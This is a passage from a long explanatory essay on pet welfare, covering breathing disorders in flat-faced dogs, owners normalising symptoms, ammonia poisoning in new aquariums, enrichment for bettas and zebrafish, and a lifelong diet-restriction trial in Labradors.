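The differences probably come more from which dogs people bring in than from how vets examine them. Breeders have little reason to test a dog that obviously wheezes, and clinics scan dogs that are already ill. Ilska and colleagues think the true rate is higher than the one they found, and their scheme had tested fewer than 1% of the French bulldogs born in any recent year. Some of the improvement over the earlier cohorts may still be real, because far fewer of the newly tested pugs were obese (17%, compared with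 61% before). The rate for these three breeds seems likely to be between a fifth and a half, but nobody has examined a random sample.

The problem extends to other breeds. In *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded 898 dogs of 14 other breeds at Cambridge and at dog shows. Only 10.9% of Pekingese and 17.4% of Japanese Chins were grade 0, meaning they had no sign of BOAS, whereas no Maltese or Pomeranian had clinically significant disease. A flat face makes the disorder more likely, but muzzle length explained only about 16% of the variation in whether dogs had any sign of it. King Charles spaniels have almost no muzzle, yet about 40% were grade 0.

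### Do French bulldogs really live only four and a half years?

*Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng et al., 2022) gives UK life expectancy at birth as 4.53 years for French bulldogs, 7.39 for English bulldogs and 12.72 for Jack Russell terriers. The French bulldog figure is probably much too low, because the breed's numbers have grown so fast.

Suppose half the dogs of a breed die at two and half at twelve, so they live seven years on average, and each year ten times as many puppies are born as were born ten years earlier. The two-year-olds dying this year come from a generation ten times as large as that of the twelve-year-olds, so they make up ten of every eleven deaths. The average age at death this year is then 2.9 years instead of seven.

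French bulldogs multiplied much faster than that. According to *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care*, their share of puppies at UK practices rose from 0.02% in 2003 to 1.46% in 2013, when half the French bulldogs in the practices' care were younger than 1.3 years. Teng and colleagues' own tables suggest the same distortion. Average remaining life expectancy fell below 18 months by age nine for English bulldogs but not until age ten for French bulldogs, which is odd if French bulldogs really live almost three years less.

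Estimates from elsewhere are higher. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany* gives a median of 8.3 years and cites 7.7 for Switzerland. Growth in the breed's numbers may distort these figures too, but even 8.3 years is short for a dog of this size, compared with about ten for beagles.

### What owners notice

Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012), in *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders*, questioned the owners of 285 dogs referred to a veterinary hospital for all kinds of reasons. Owners reported how often their dog struggled for breath and what noises it made in four situations, which gave a score out of 40. The researchers classed 31 dogs as having brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, and the median score for those dogs was 20. But when asked directly, 58% of their owners said their dog did not have a breathing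 problem.

With only 31 dogs, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 40 to 75%. The contradiction in the owners' answers is more informative than the percentage. On the same questionnaire, they reported the noise and the struggle to breathe but did not count them as a problem. This is normalisation, which means treating a sign of illness as normal for the breed.

A much larger survey found the same pattern. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reports answers from 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs, mostly in the UK. Based on the owners' answers, 39.1% of the dogs had breathing scores in the range that suggests clinical disease, but only 17.9% of owners thought their dog had a breathing problem. So even if all of those owners had a dog in that range, more than half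 the dogs in it belonged to someone who saw no problem.

In the same survey, 19.9% of owners said their dog had already had surgery to correct a problem caused by its shape, such as widening its nostrils or repairing its eyelids. Yet 70.9% rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. Compared with the average for its breed, 63.1% thought their dog was healthier and only 6.8% thought it was less healthy.

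Some of this optimism may be justified. Half the dogs were younger than about 2.2 years, and a young dog may well be healthier than its breed's average, which includes old dogs. Most of the dogs also scored below the clinical range for breathing. But some owners were mistaken. Since 70.9% and 39.1% add up to 110%, at least one owner in ten rated their dog's health highly while describing signs of airway disease in it.

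Liu and colleagues compared owners' reports with vets' examinations of their dogs. Of the 70 French bulldogs volunteered for the study, 30 had clinically significant BOAS on the exercise test, and the owners of 18 of those 30 (60%) said their dog never or rarely breathed loudly or with difficulty during exercise. The researchers checked the vets' grades, but not the owners' answers, directly against airflow measurements. A computer program given only a dog's airflow agreed with the vets' grades for 19 of 20 new dogs.

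The 58% and 60% figures are similar, but the two groups of owners had made different mistakes. Owners in Packer, Hendricks and Burn's study reported the signs but denied that their dogs had a problem, while owners in Liu's study denied the signs themselves. Liu's owners may have stopped hearing a noise that was always there, or they may have judged "loud" by the standards of other French bulldogs. In the second case, normalisation had affected their description of the dog as well as their opinion of it.

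### Owners who knew the breed was unhealthy

Many owners already know about these problems, so telling them is less likely to help. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* (Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 452 French bulldog owners, 56% of whom said the breed was less healthy than others. About the same number considered breathing problems a serious issue for the breed. But 64% thought their own dog was healthier than other French bulldogs, and only 8% thought it was less healthy. Of the 370 who planned to get another dog, 81% said they were likely to choose a French bulldog again.

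In *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!*, 77.5% of 320 Italian owners of flat-faced dogs said they had been aware of the breathing disorder before they got the dog, and 95.3% liked the flat face. Owners may misremember what they knew, or overstate it because admitting to an uninformed purchase is embarrassing. Both surveys also came after years of publicity about these breeds, so ignorance may have explained more of the early boom than it explains now. But it cannot be the main reason a Danish owner who calls the breed unhealthy buys another one.

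Normalisation fits better with how owners treat the dogs they have. In the Danish survey, over 90% of owners whose dogs had spinal disease or allergies had taken them to a vet about it, but only 60% of those who reported breathing problems had. Proschowsky and colleagues suggest that the cost of surgery may put some owners off. That may be part of the reason, but spinal surgery is expensive too. A more likely reason is that a dog with a bad back suddenly cannot walk, while a dog that has snorted since it was a puppy seems no different from usual. Normalisation is also hard to undo. Proschowsky and colleagues cite a British study in which people became more aware of BOAS after being taught about it, but still tended to see its signs as normal.

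Owners' attachment to their dogs explains why they would buy the same breed again better than why they first chose it, because a buyer cannot be attached to a puppy they haven't met. Rowena Packer, who led the 2019 survey, said that with these dogs "emotional forces may trump rationality", and the owners surveyed were very close to their animals. Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?*, used the same 2,168 answers and found that 93.0% of owners would own their breed again, and that owners who felt closer to their dogs were more likely to say so. Many praised the dogs' affection, and they may be right, since McGreevy and colleagues cite evidence that flat-faced dogs make more eye contact and are better at following a pointing finger.

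Illness does not seem to weaken people's attachment to their dogs. Proschowsky and colleagues describe an earlier Danish study in which owners of Chihuahuas and Cavalier King Charles spaniels were more attached to their dogs when the dogs had more problems. Nursing a sick animal may bring people closer to it. If so, owners could become most attached to the breeds that need the most care.

The 93% figure should be read with some caution because owners could answer only yes or no. The earlier Danish study also allowed answers such as "maybe" and "no plan", and only about a third of its French bulldog owners planned to get the same breed again. Packer and colleagues also found that the odds of an owner wanting the breed again fell by almost half for each extra breathing-related problem the owner recognised.

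However, that only works for problems the owner recognises. An owner who thinks snorting is normal for the breed has no bad experience to learn from, and goes back to the breeder satisfied. I think most buyers now know that the breed has problems and accept the risk, partly because they expect their own dog to be healthy. Many probably then see its symptoms as normal and don't realise that it isn't healthy, and attachment leads them to buy another. Ignorance of the basic facts probably accounts for a minority of purchases.

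### Why a flat face appeals

The usual explanation for the appeal of these dogs is what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema. A large round head, big low-set eyes, full cheeks and a small nose make adults feel tender and protective, and a pug keeps these features all its life. Among the Italian owners, 88.8% liked the dog's human-like face and 64.7% liked that its appearance made them feel protective.

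*Selection for Short-Nose and Small Size Creates a Behavioural Trade-Off in Dogs* describes the appeal of baby-like faces as the most widely accepted explanation, but lists others, including fashion and status, which could all be true. Fashion would better explain the timing of the boom in flat-faced dogs, since human babies looked the same before it began. The appeal may not require an extremely flat face. In a worldwide survey described in *Are Brachycephalic Dogs Really Cute?*, people preferred pictures of mildly flat-faced rabbits.

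Buyers of flat-faced dogs also seem to give health less weight. Belshaw and Wensley report in *Discussing Brachycephalic Health with Current and Prospective Dog Owners* that owners of every kind of dog put good companionship first, but owners of flat-faced breeds cared more than others about appearance and less about health and long life.

### How a taste for faces changes a throat

No breeder sets out to produce a narrow airway. To see how one can result anyway, we can use the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait will change in one generation:

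response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between a trait's average in the animals chosen as parents and its average in the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their young. If heritability is 0, choosing unusual parents changes nothing, and if it is 1, the puppies on average match their parents.

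In a hypothetical breed, muzzles average 0.30 times the length of the skull behind them. Buyers like babyish faces, so breeders choose parents that average 0.26, a selection differential of −0.04. If heritability is 0.5, half of that difference passes to the next generation, whose average falls to 0.28.

Now suppose that the airway averages 10 mm across, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and that some of the genes that shorten the muzzle also narrow the airway. Geneticists describe this overlap with a genetic correlation, which we can set at 0.5. If both traits are equally heritable, the airway changes by half as many standard deviations as the muzzle. The muzzle has shortened by 0.4 standard deviations, so the airway narrows by 0.2, which is 0.2 mm. If breeders go on choosing in the same way, the changes add up:

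| Generation | Muzzle length relative to skull | Airway width | Resistance to airflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 10 mm | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9 mm | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 8 mm | 2.4 |

By the tenth generation, the dogs have roughly the muzzle of a modern pug, which averages 0.11, and breathing is more than twice as hard, although nobody has chosen a dog for its airway. A change of 0.2 mm per generation is too small for a breeder to notice, especially one who compares each litter with its parents.

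These numbers are invented, and real selection is more complicated. Heritability changes as a breed uses up its genetic variation, and Ilska and colleagues note that nobody has published an estimate of the genetic correlation between muzzle length and BOAS. They did estimate the heritability of the breathing grade, at 0.21 in English bulldogs, 0.28 in pugs and 0.45 in French bulldogs. In French bulldogs, they also found a genetic correlation of 0.59 between narrow nostrils and a worse grade, so at least one visible facial feature shares genes with poor breathing. The same equation applies to selection for better breathing, so breeders can use breathing tests to choose healthier parents.

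In the wild, natural selection would also limit these breathing problems, because a wolf that could not run without gasping would leave few cubs. Veterinary care removes much of that pressure, because a surgeon can open a dog's airway and deliver its puppies. In Packer and colleagues' 2019 survey, about 43% of the French and English bulldog bitches that had been bred from had needed at least one caesarean. Each operation helped the dog that had it, but also allowed dogs that could not reproduce unaided to pass on their shape.

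The written breed standard has done little to counter this. The British standard for French bulldogs, the official description of how the breed should look, has included "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, but only 6.2% of the French bulldogs in Ilska and colleagues' data had fully open nostrils. Dog shows don't explain the whole problem. More than half of the recent French bulldogs on the kennel club's register had coat colours that the standard doesn't recognise, so much of the boom came from breeders selling to the public rather than trying to win prizes.

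### Can breeding harm a dog that would not otherwise exist?

A breeder might reply that breeding a pug does not wrong it. A different mating would have produced a different dog, from a different egg and sperm, so this pug could only have existed with the parents and the face it has. If its life is worth living on the whole, breeding it has not made it worse off.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, a name from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (2012), Clare Palmer applies it to pedigree dogs. She points out that if harming an animal means making it worse off than it would otherwise have been, breeding a dog with unavoidable health problems does not seem to harm it. Yet many people still feel such breeding is wrong, and Palmer asks what could justify that feeling.

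One reply is that we can compare outcomes without comparing how any one dog fares in each. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. A breeder who could raise either five healthy puppies or five that struggle to breathe makes the world worse by choosing the second litter, even though no puppy could have been in both.

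This choice exists in practice. In *A solution right under our nose?*, vets graded pugs and two kinds of pug cross. None of the pugs was grade 0, but all 51 Jugs (pug crossed with Jack Russell) and 47 of 48 Puggles (pug crossed with beagle) were. Parfit's principle is less useful when a buyer would have a pug or no dog at all, because the number of dogs then changes. Philosophers disagree about whether it is better for a dog with a poor but worthwhile life to exist than for no dog to exist.

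Another reply is to define harm without a comparison. On this view, causing a creature to be in a bad state, such as constant breathlessness, harms it, whether or not it could have existed in a better one. But every life contains some pain, so breeding any dog would count as harming it. A defender can answer that ordinary pain is worth accepting for a good life, while the pug's breathlessness was avoidable for dogs in general and brought no benefit except a look that people like. But this answer again depends on comparing the pug with other dogs that might have lived instead.

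The argument assumes that the dog's life is worth living, which may be false for a dog that can barely sleep, exercise or keep cool. If it is false, even a defender of the breeder would have to admit that the dog is worse off for having been born. The argument also does not excuse anything that happens after birth. An owner who overfeeds a pug, or leaves its wheezing untreated in the belief that all pugs wheeze, makes an existing dog worse off than it could have been.

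I find the comparison of outcomes the most convincing reply. Even if the objection is right that a particular pug has no grievance against its breeder, the breeder may still have chosen badly. People who want a small, affectionate dog could have one that breathes freely, and they would only have to accept a less flat face.

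## How do aquarium fish fare with keepers who mean well?

A fish with damaged gills makes no sound that a person in the room would notice, and its face doesn't change. A pug's struggle for breath is at least audible, even if its owner thinks the noise is normal. Yet a fish's keeper controls far more of its life than a dog's owner does. The keeper chooses its food, light, warmth and company, and also the chemistry of the water it breathes and excretes into. If the water is bad, the fish has to keep breathing it, whereas a dog in a stuffy room can go and lie by the door.

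Fish show signs of trouble, but a keeper has to know them. Gill covers beat faster when a fish is short of oxygen, and colours may fade under stress. A fish rubbing itself on the tank is often trying to get rid of parasites, according to an article in The Conversation, though a child might think it was playing.

### Do fish feel pain?

Most scientists who study the question now think that fish feel pain. Fish have nerve endings that respond to injury and fibres that carry the signal to the brain. According to *Fish Welfare in the Ornamental Trade*, fish in pain stop their normal activities and behave in unusual ways that are more than reflexes, and painkillers reduce these changes. Zebrafish will also stay in unfavourable water to get a painkiller, which suggests that they feel pain. Sceptics argue that fish might react to injury without feeling anything, because they lack a neocortex, the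 layered outer part of the brain on which human pain seems to depend. But birds lack a neocortex too, and few people doubt that birds feel pain. Still, researchers have tested only a few of the thousands of species that people keep. Bad water also kills fish, so it is a failure of care whether or not they feel pain.

### How extra food can poison a new tank

Fish release ammonia through their gills as they break down protein, and droppings and uneaten food give off more as they rot. In an established aquarium, the gravel and filter contain *Nitrosomonas* bacteria, which turn the ammonia into nitrite, and *Nitrospira* bacteria, which turn the nitrite into nitrate. Nitrite is also poisonous, but nitrate is much less harmful, and the keeper removes it by changing some of the water.

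A new tank has almost none of these bacteria, although its water looks clear. They live on ammonia and nitrite, so they start to multiply only when those poisons appear, and they multiply slowly. Rate My Fish Tank's *Beginner Aquarium Mistakes That Kill Fish in the First 30 Days*, a guide for hobbyists, says they typically take four to six weeks to establish. The Farm Transparency Project, an animal advocacy group, gives the same figure. The guide warns against the common mistake of buying ten fish for a ten-gallon tank on the first day.

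How dangerous the ammonia is depends on the acidity of the water. Most of it picks up a hydrogen ion and becomes ammonium, which does little harm. The rest, called un-ionised ammonia, passes easily through the gills. At 25 °C, its share of the total is:

un-ionised share = 1 / (1 + 10^(9.25 − pH))

Un-ionized ammonia, the more toxic form, makes up 0.6% of total ammonia at pH 7 and 5.3% at pH 8. Many home test kits measure only the total, so a tank at pH 8 can contain about nine times as much of the toxic form as a tank at pH 7 with the same reading.

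Laboratories that keep zebrafish set very low limits for ammonia and nitrite. Krachni, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction of artificial plants has no detrimental or beneficial effects*, kept ammonia below 0.05 mg per litre and nitrite below 0.02 mg. Byrd, Theil and colleagues (2024), in *Pebble to the Metal*, used limits of 0.02 mg for ammonia and 0.05 mg for nitrite. Lethal concentrations are higher and vary widely. A few days at about 0.1 mg of un-ionised ammonia per litre can kill the most sensitive freshwater fish, while the hardiest survive more than 2 mg. The lethal level of nitrite ranges from under 1 mg per litre to over 100 mg, depending on the species and the water's salt content.

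Suppose a keeper puts ten small fish into 40 litres of new water at pH 8 and feeds them a quarter of a gram of flakes a day. If the flakes are 40% protein, and protein is about 16% nitrogen, the daily food contains 16 mg of nitrogen. If the fish release half of that nitrogen as ammonia, the concentration of ammonia nitrogen rises by 0.2 mg per litre each day.

Now suppose the keeper doubles the food to help the fish settle in, but the fish leave the extra. Nearly all the nitrogen in the leftovers can turn into ammonia, which adds another 0.4 mg per litre each day and triples the daily amount.

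| Day | Normal feeding: total ammonia | Normal feeding: un-ionised | Double feeding: total ammonia | Double feeding: un-ionised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 4.2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 6.0 | 0.32 |

The figures are in milligrams of nitrogen per litre. They assume that nobody changes the water, no bacteria have grown yet and leftovers rot at once, so a real tank would get worse somewhat more slowly. Even if the laboratories' limits refer only to un-ionised ammonia, the normally fed tank exceeds the lower limit on day two and the higher one on day five. The overfed tank exceeds them on days one and two.

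After two or three weeks, *Nitrosomonas* may be numerous enough to bring the ammonia down, but then nitrite builds up because *Nitrospira* are still scarce. Nitrite enters the blood and stops it carrying oxygen properly, so fish may gasp at the surface even in well-aerated water. A keeper can easily mistake this for begging and feed them again. Between the fourth and sixth week, the nitrite falls too, and the water becomes fairly safe for any fish still alive.

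Medicine can make matters worse. Arapi and Cable (2025) note in *Survey-based insights into treatments of infectious diseases in freshwater ornamental fish* that treating fish can destroy the bacteria in the filter and raise ammonia and nitrite again. A keeper who medicates listless fish may therefore add to the ammonia and nitrite that made them listless.

Feeding less helps, since most healthy adult fish can go for days without food, and so does changing part of the water often. It is better still to add a source of ammonia to the tank for a month before buying any fish, so that the bacteria that break it down can grow. But feeding a fish less when it looks hungry can feel cruel, and few families want to look at an empty tank for a month.

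### How much room does a fighting fish use?

A fish can have water good enough to survive in and still have very little to do. The Siamese fighting fish, or betta, is an extreme case. It can breathe air at the surface, so it survives in still water that would suffocate many other fish. Males attack each other, so pet shops keep them alone, often in bowls of about half a litre.

Researchers at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland tested how container size and furnishings affect the fish's behaviour. They watched eight males in containers of 0.5, 10, 38 and 208 litres, with each size in a bare version and one with gravel, live plants and a large rock. Every fish spent about a day in each of the eight containers before the researchers observed it there for ten minutes.

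The fish spent significantly less time swimming in the half-litre bowls than in any of the tanks. In large tanks they swam for more than half the time, although bettas are weak swimmers and often shelter under plants. Going from 10 to 208 litres made no clear difference. Fish with gravel, plants and rocks did not swim for longer, but they stopped and started more often, which the researchers read as more varied behaviour.

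A team in Singapore gave its fish longer to settle. Thirteen males spent a week in each of four furnished containers, and the team filmed them for 40 minutes on the last day. They swam an average of 92 seconds more per ten minutes in a 19.3-litre tank than in a 1.5-litre jar, and 75 seconds more than in a 5.6-litre tank. They also foraged more in the largest tank. If both experiments are right, a betta benefits from extra space up to a point between 6 and 20 litres, which fits the Cleveland team's recommendation of at least 10.

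In the Singapore study, fish were far more likely to pace, swimming back and forth or in circles, in a 3.3-litre tank than in the jar. The team attributes this to the jar's lack of room. Fish in the jar hovered on the spot instead, for 53 seconds longer in every ten minutes than in the 3.3-litre tank. An observer who counted only pacing would have concluded that the smallest container was the best home.

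The same team also tried a bare 19.3-litre tank, where the fish foraged less and paced more than in the furnished tank of the same size. But the fish always went into the bare tank last and stayed only three days, so some of the difference may come from the order. In the furnished tanks, they spent 47% of their resting time on or against plants and other objects.

Neither experiment shows that the fish enjoyed swimming. Both used few fish, and individuals differed a great deal (six of the thirteen in Singapore never paced). But bettas swim readily when they have room and clearly swim much less in a bowl, which counts against the bowl on the natural living account and probably on the feelings account too.

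A keeper who feels sorry for a solitary betta might want to give it a companion. The Cleveland team put pairs of males together in tanks of up to 378 litres, the largest of which gave them nearly as much room as wild males have. The fish approached and threatened each other less often in the larger tanks, but attacks did not become rarer. In 36 of the 64 trials, one fish bit the other within half an hour. People have bred these fish for about a thousand years, and the researchers suggest that domestic males may never stop being aggressive.

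### Gravel, plants and a picture of pebbles

Zebrafish are small, striped shoaling fish, popular in home aquariums and even more so in laboratories, so researchers have tested their preferences more often than those of most pet fish. In *What Do Zebrafish Want?*, Schroeder, Jones and colleagues (2014) found that groups preferred gravel, sand and plants to bare tanks, with the strongest preference for gravel and, more surprisingly, a picture of gravel on the bottom of the tank. In pairs, the choice also depended on which fish was dominant. *Enrichment for Laboratory Zebrafish*, a review of such tests, reports that the fish preferred a bare compartment to one with an air stone, the device that sends up a stream of bubbles in many home tanks.

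Byrd and colleagues tested the picture more thoroughly with 40 zebrafish, some alone and some in groups of four. They slid a picture of pebbles under half of each tank and counted the fish in each half every five minutes. At other times, they let the fish see their neighbours from only one half of the tank. Fish that lived alone preferred the half with the picture about as strongly as the half with a view of other fish. Those in groups preferred the picture or the view only when it was at the back of the tank, perhaps because they felt safer further from people.

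The researchers then put pictures under the whole floor of some tanks for a week and measured cortisol in the water. Levels were lower in tanks with pictures, which makes it less likely that the fish had only been choosing the less bad side. Single fish with a picture had about as much cortisol as groups without one. Byrd and colleagues conclude that the picture made up for living alone, but 16 tanks are too few to establish that the two conditions are equal. A sheet of printed paper offers no shelter or food, and a person would not readily think to give one to a fish.

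Plants don't always help, though they seem a safer guess. Krachni and colleagues followed eight pairs of zebrafish tanks for a year, with plastic plants fixed to the left wall of one tank in each pair. Survival to adulthood was 77% with plants and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance, and the fish with plants did not lay more eggs. When the researchers photographed the tanks with people in the room, 36% of the fish in planted tanks were on the left, where the plants were, compared with 49% in tanks without plants. After everyone had gone home, the figure for planted tanks was 44%.

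This seems to contradict Schroeder and colleagues, but Krachni's tanks held only 8 litres and around 30 fish, so the plants took up swimming space that the shoal needed. All the tanks also had pictures of gravel underneath. The photographs came from only four tanks of each kind, so the number of pictures makes the result look more certain than it is. Zebrafish probably want plants when there is also enough open water, so a keeper who adds more plants to a small tank may be improving it mainly for the people looking at it.

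### Do 80% of marine fish die before anyone buys them?

A widely repeated claim is that up to 80% of marine aquarium fish die before sale. Its earliest source appears to be a press release from WWF-Philippines (2013), a branch of the conservation charity. According to the release, as many as 90% of the fish that reach a buyer die within a year. If both figures are right, only 2 in every 100 fish survive, which matches the release's headline estimate of 98 deaths. The release includes no data or method, and it ends with the claim that 90 fish die for each one that lives, although its own figures imply 49.

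Mongabay's *98 of marine fish headed for the aquarium trade die* (2013) reports that the numbers came from months of interviews with exporters and hobbyists in the Philippines, who knew the trade well but were estimating. Some fish there die because collectors squirt cyanide into the reef to stun them. The local hobbyists were also seeing some of the worst survivors because, according to a WWF spokesman, shops in Manila often sell fish that exporters have rejected as too small, wounded or sick.

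The claim then spread well beyond the Philippines. MRCVSonline's *Majority of reptiles and fish die within a year*, a British veterinary news story, reports WWF figures alongside the number of pet fish imported into the UK. But about 90% of the fish in the trade are tropical freshwater species, and an estimate for wild marine fish is weak evidence about them.

Counts from shops are very different. Smith (2014), in *Mortality in the Ornamental Fish Retail Sector*, a University of Kent thesis, found that 19 British shops lost 5% of 32,204 tropical freshwater fish, and 13 lost 9% of 1,004 marine fish. Among marine fish, losses were slightly higher for wild-caught fish than for captive-bred ones (10% against 8%), but among freshwater fish they were higher for captive-bred ones (6% against 3%). Losses of a single species in a single shop ranged from none to every fish.

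These counts don't refute the 80% claim, because they cover only the last stage before sale. If 9% of marine fish die in the shop and 80% die before sale, then about 78% die before they reach the shop. That is possible on some routes. A student thesis by Casiraghi cites an estimate that 75 to 80% of Banggai cardinalfish, a small striped species from Indonesia, die before export. Hakai Magazine's *The Price of Rejection* describes research in Papua New Guinea, where the trade rejected at least a quarter of the fish that collectors caught. People usually dumped the rejected fish back in the sea, and these fish never appeared in export records.

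Arapi and Cable put deaths in the trade at 2 to 73% and warn that such figures are often estimates. So the 80% figure may be about right for delicate species that collectors catch with cyanide and ship badly. It is a guess as an average for marine fish, and almost certainly far too high for aquarium fish in general.

### Deaths at home

Even less is known about what happens after the sale, and nobody seems to have followed a representative sample of fish from purchase to death. Loh, Walster and colleagues describe informal polls of veterinary students. More than half had kept fish, but fewer than 10% still did, and the most common reason for stopping was "They always died." The polls don't show how many fish died or at what age. But a goldfish can live for more than ten years, so a child whose goldfish are well cared for should not see many of them die.

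Smith asked British keepers to rate their own understanding of fish care and to report how well their fish had survived. Among the 96 who answered both questions, the correlation was only 0.25. Even this weak link is hard to interpret, because knowledge may keep fish alive, but keepers whose fish have survived may also come to think they know a lot.

### Whom keepers ask

Unlike most dog owners, fish keepers often can't find a vet who treats their animals. In Cameron, Johnson and Harvey (2024), *Ornamental fish ownership in Aotearoa / New Zealand*, 67% of respondents would turn to a search engine or an online forum if their fish became ill, and 64% would ask a specialist in fish care. Only 38% would consult a vet. One person asked, "How do you even take a fish to the vets?" Even so, 72% thought that veterinary clinics should treat fish.

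The survey had only 58 respondents, 33 of whom kept fish. Almost half worked with animals or in conservation, and the researchers recruited partly through fish-keeping groups, so typical owners probably know less. Still, expertise does seem to be in short supply. Cameron and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of hobbyists complained of too little access to veterinary care, and they note that vets sometimes send fish owners to pet shops.

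Arapi and Cable's larger survey had 350 respondents, mostly in the UK, including 186 hobbyists and 129 shop workers. Among shop workers, 71% isolated sick fish, compared with 28% of hobbyists. Hobbyists usually waited for signs of disease before treating it and preferred plant-based products. Arapi and Cable think the hobbyists wanted to spare their fish unnecessary stress. Only about half of all respondents completed the manufacturer's recommended course of treatment. The others stopped when the signs disappeared or a few days later, which can leave some parasites or bacteria alive.

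When Arapi and Cable asked which treatments worked best, people named the ones they were already using. They may have settled on those treatments because they worked, or they may have misjudged them, as owners of arthritic dogs did when they thought their pets had improved on a placebo. A force plate can correct the dog owners' mistake by measuring how much weight a dog puts on each leg, but fish keepers have no similar tool.

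Respondents also said they checked their water regularly, but The Conversation reports that many hobbyists don't follow guidelines on water quality. The survey went out through a pet retailer's mailing list and a society of guppy keepers, so it probably reached unusually careful people. Some may also have given the answer they thought they should.

At the other extreme, some hobbyists know more than most professionals. Cameron and colleagues cite research showing that fish keepers have been more successful than scientists at breeding ornamental species. Some aquarists reproduce the conditions of a particular stretch of river. One New Zealand respondent had already worked out what was wrong and visited the vet only to get medicines.

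Breeding shows that fish are in reasonable physical condition, but it is weaker evidence that they live well, since Krachni and colleagues found that young zebrafish breed readily even in bare tanks. Experienced hobbyists are also a selected group, because many people give up after their first fish die. Better evidence comes from Krachni's laboratory, where staff monitored the water constantly and did not have to remove any fish for illness in a year. Most home keepers can't match that equipment, but what they mostly lack in the case of the new-tank disaster is knowledge, since a cheap test kit and a month's patience would prevent it.

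### The fish or the display?

Knowledge helps only if the keeper wants to use it, and people keep fish for different reasons. In New Zealand, according to figures that Cameron and colleagues cite, 34% of owners treat fish as a hobby and 22% keep them as children's pets. *Fish Welfare in the Ornamental Trade* argues that many people treat fish as disposable ornaments, and that the word "ornamental" encourages them to.

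The price of fish also affects their care. A respondent in New Zealand disliked seeing fish unwell, but pointed out that they cost less than $20 each and that killing them would be cheaper than a $60 consultation. WWF-Philippines would like marine fish to cost more, so that only people with the money and time to look after them would buy them. That seems plausible, though keepers who can afford higher prices might not be any more attentive.

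Caring about the display can be good for the fish. Cameron and colleagues found that keepers tend to value the aquarium as a whole more than the individual fish. But fish that share water mostly thrive or sicken together, and a keeper who wants a beautiful tank has good reason to keep ammonia low, because dead fish and cloudy water spoil the view.

What looks good to people can be bad for the fish, as with a betta in a vase or lights that stay on all night. One fish can also do badly in a tank that is otherwise healthy. A larger fish may chase a smaller one away from food every day, and a keeper admiring the whole tank may not notice that the smaller one has stopped coming out from behind the filter.

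## When does overruling an animal's wishes do it good?

Owners know better than their animals on some matters, even though they often misread them. A dog doesn't know that overeating could make its hips hurt years later, and nobody can explain this to it. An owner who feeds the dog less than it wants is being paternalistic, which means overriding someone's wishes for their own good. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from an experiment on 48 Labrador retrievers that lasted their whole lives.

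### The Labradors that ate a quarter less

The pet food company Purina ran and paid for the trial, which began in 1987. *Effects of diet restriction on life span and age-related changes in dogs* (Kealy, Lawler and colleagues, 2002) reported its main results. The researchers paired puppies from seven litters with littermates of the same sex and similar weight, and chose at random which puppy in each pair would eat less. From eight weeks old, one puppy ate as much dry food as it wanted, and the other got 75% of the amount its sibling had eaten the day before, of the same food.

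When the dogs were three and a quarter years old, the researchers stopped letting the first group decide how much to eat, because some of those dogs would have become seriously obese. Each dog in that group then got a fixed ration based on its ideal weight, and its sibling still got a quarter less. For most of their lives, neither group ate freely, and a dog that did would probably have fared worse than the dogs in either group.

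| | Fuller ration | A quarter less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median lifespan | 11.2 years | 13.0 years |
| Hip arthritis on X-ray at age 2 | 42% | 4% |
| Hip arthritis on X-ray at age 5 | 52% | 13% |
| Hip arthritis on X-ray by the end of the trial | 83% | 50% |
| Arthritis in two or more types of joint at age 8 | 77% | 10% |
| Median age at first long-term treatment for any chronic condition | 9.9 years | 12.0 years |

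Nine of the 24 lean dogs were still alive when the last of their more heavily fed siblings died. The lean dogs also needed treatment for arthritis about three years later than their siblings did, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service.

The siblings shared parents, a colony, a brand of food and a team of vets, so the size of the ration is the only plausible cause of such large differences. The lifespans depend partly on human judgement, since the vets put down 46 of the 48 dogs when treatment no longer helped enough. But the vets followed rules written for the whole colony, and the X-rays, which leave less room for judgement, show an even larger gap.

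The lean dogs would have eaten more if they could. Their siblings, while they had the choice, ate a third more and got fat. Appetite is a particularly bad guide in this breed. *Overweight and Obesity in Dogs and Cats* (Quinn and Quain, 2026) describes a missing stretch of DNA in some Labradors that goes with a stronger drive to eat and more body fat. It also reports that genetic risk of obesity is more common in assistance dogs than in pet Labradors, possibly because a dog that badly wants food is easier to train with it. If so, people have increased the hunger that owners now have to refuse by breeding dogs that were easier to train.

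The trial provides less evidence about how the restriction felt to the dogs. Motion monitors and video showed little difference in activity between the groups, and the lean dogs were not aggressive, but they could still have spent much of the day wanting food. Quinn and Quain accept that cutting food can cause hunger and anxiety. They also cite David Mellor's argument that some hunger is normal, because without it an animal would have no reason to eat. The lean Labradors averaged 4.6 on a nine-point scale of body condition, on which 5 is ideal, so they were not starving. For a dog at that weight, several more years without arthritis seem worth some extra hunger before meals.

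A later study, *Exceptional longevity and potential determinants of successful ageing*, followed 39 Labradors on controlled feeding. Nearly 90% reached the breed's expected 12 years, and 28% lived to at least 15.6. The study had no comparison group, so good genes or attentive staff may explain some of the dogs' longevity.

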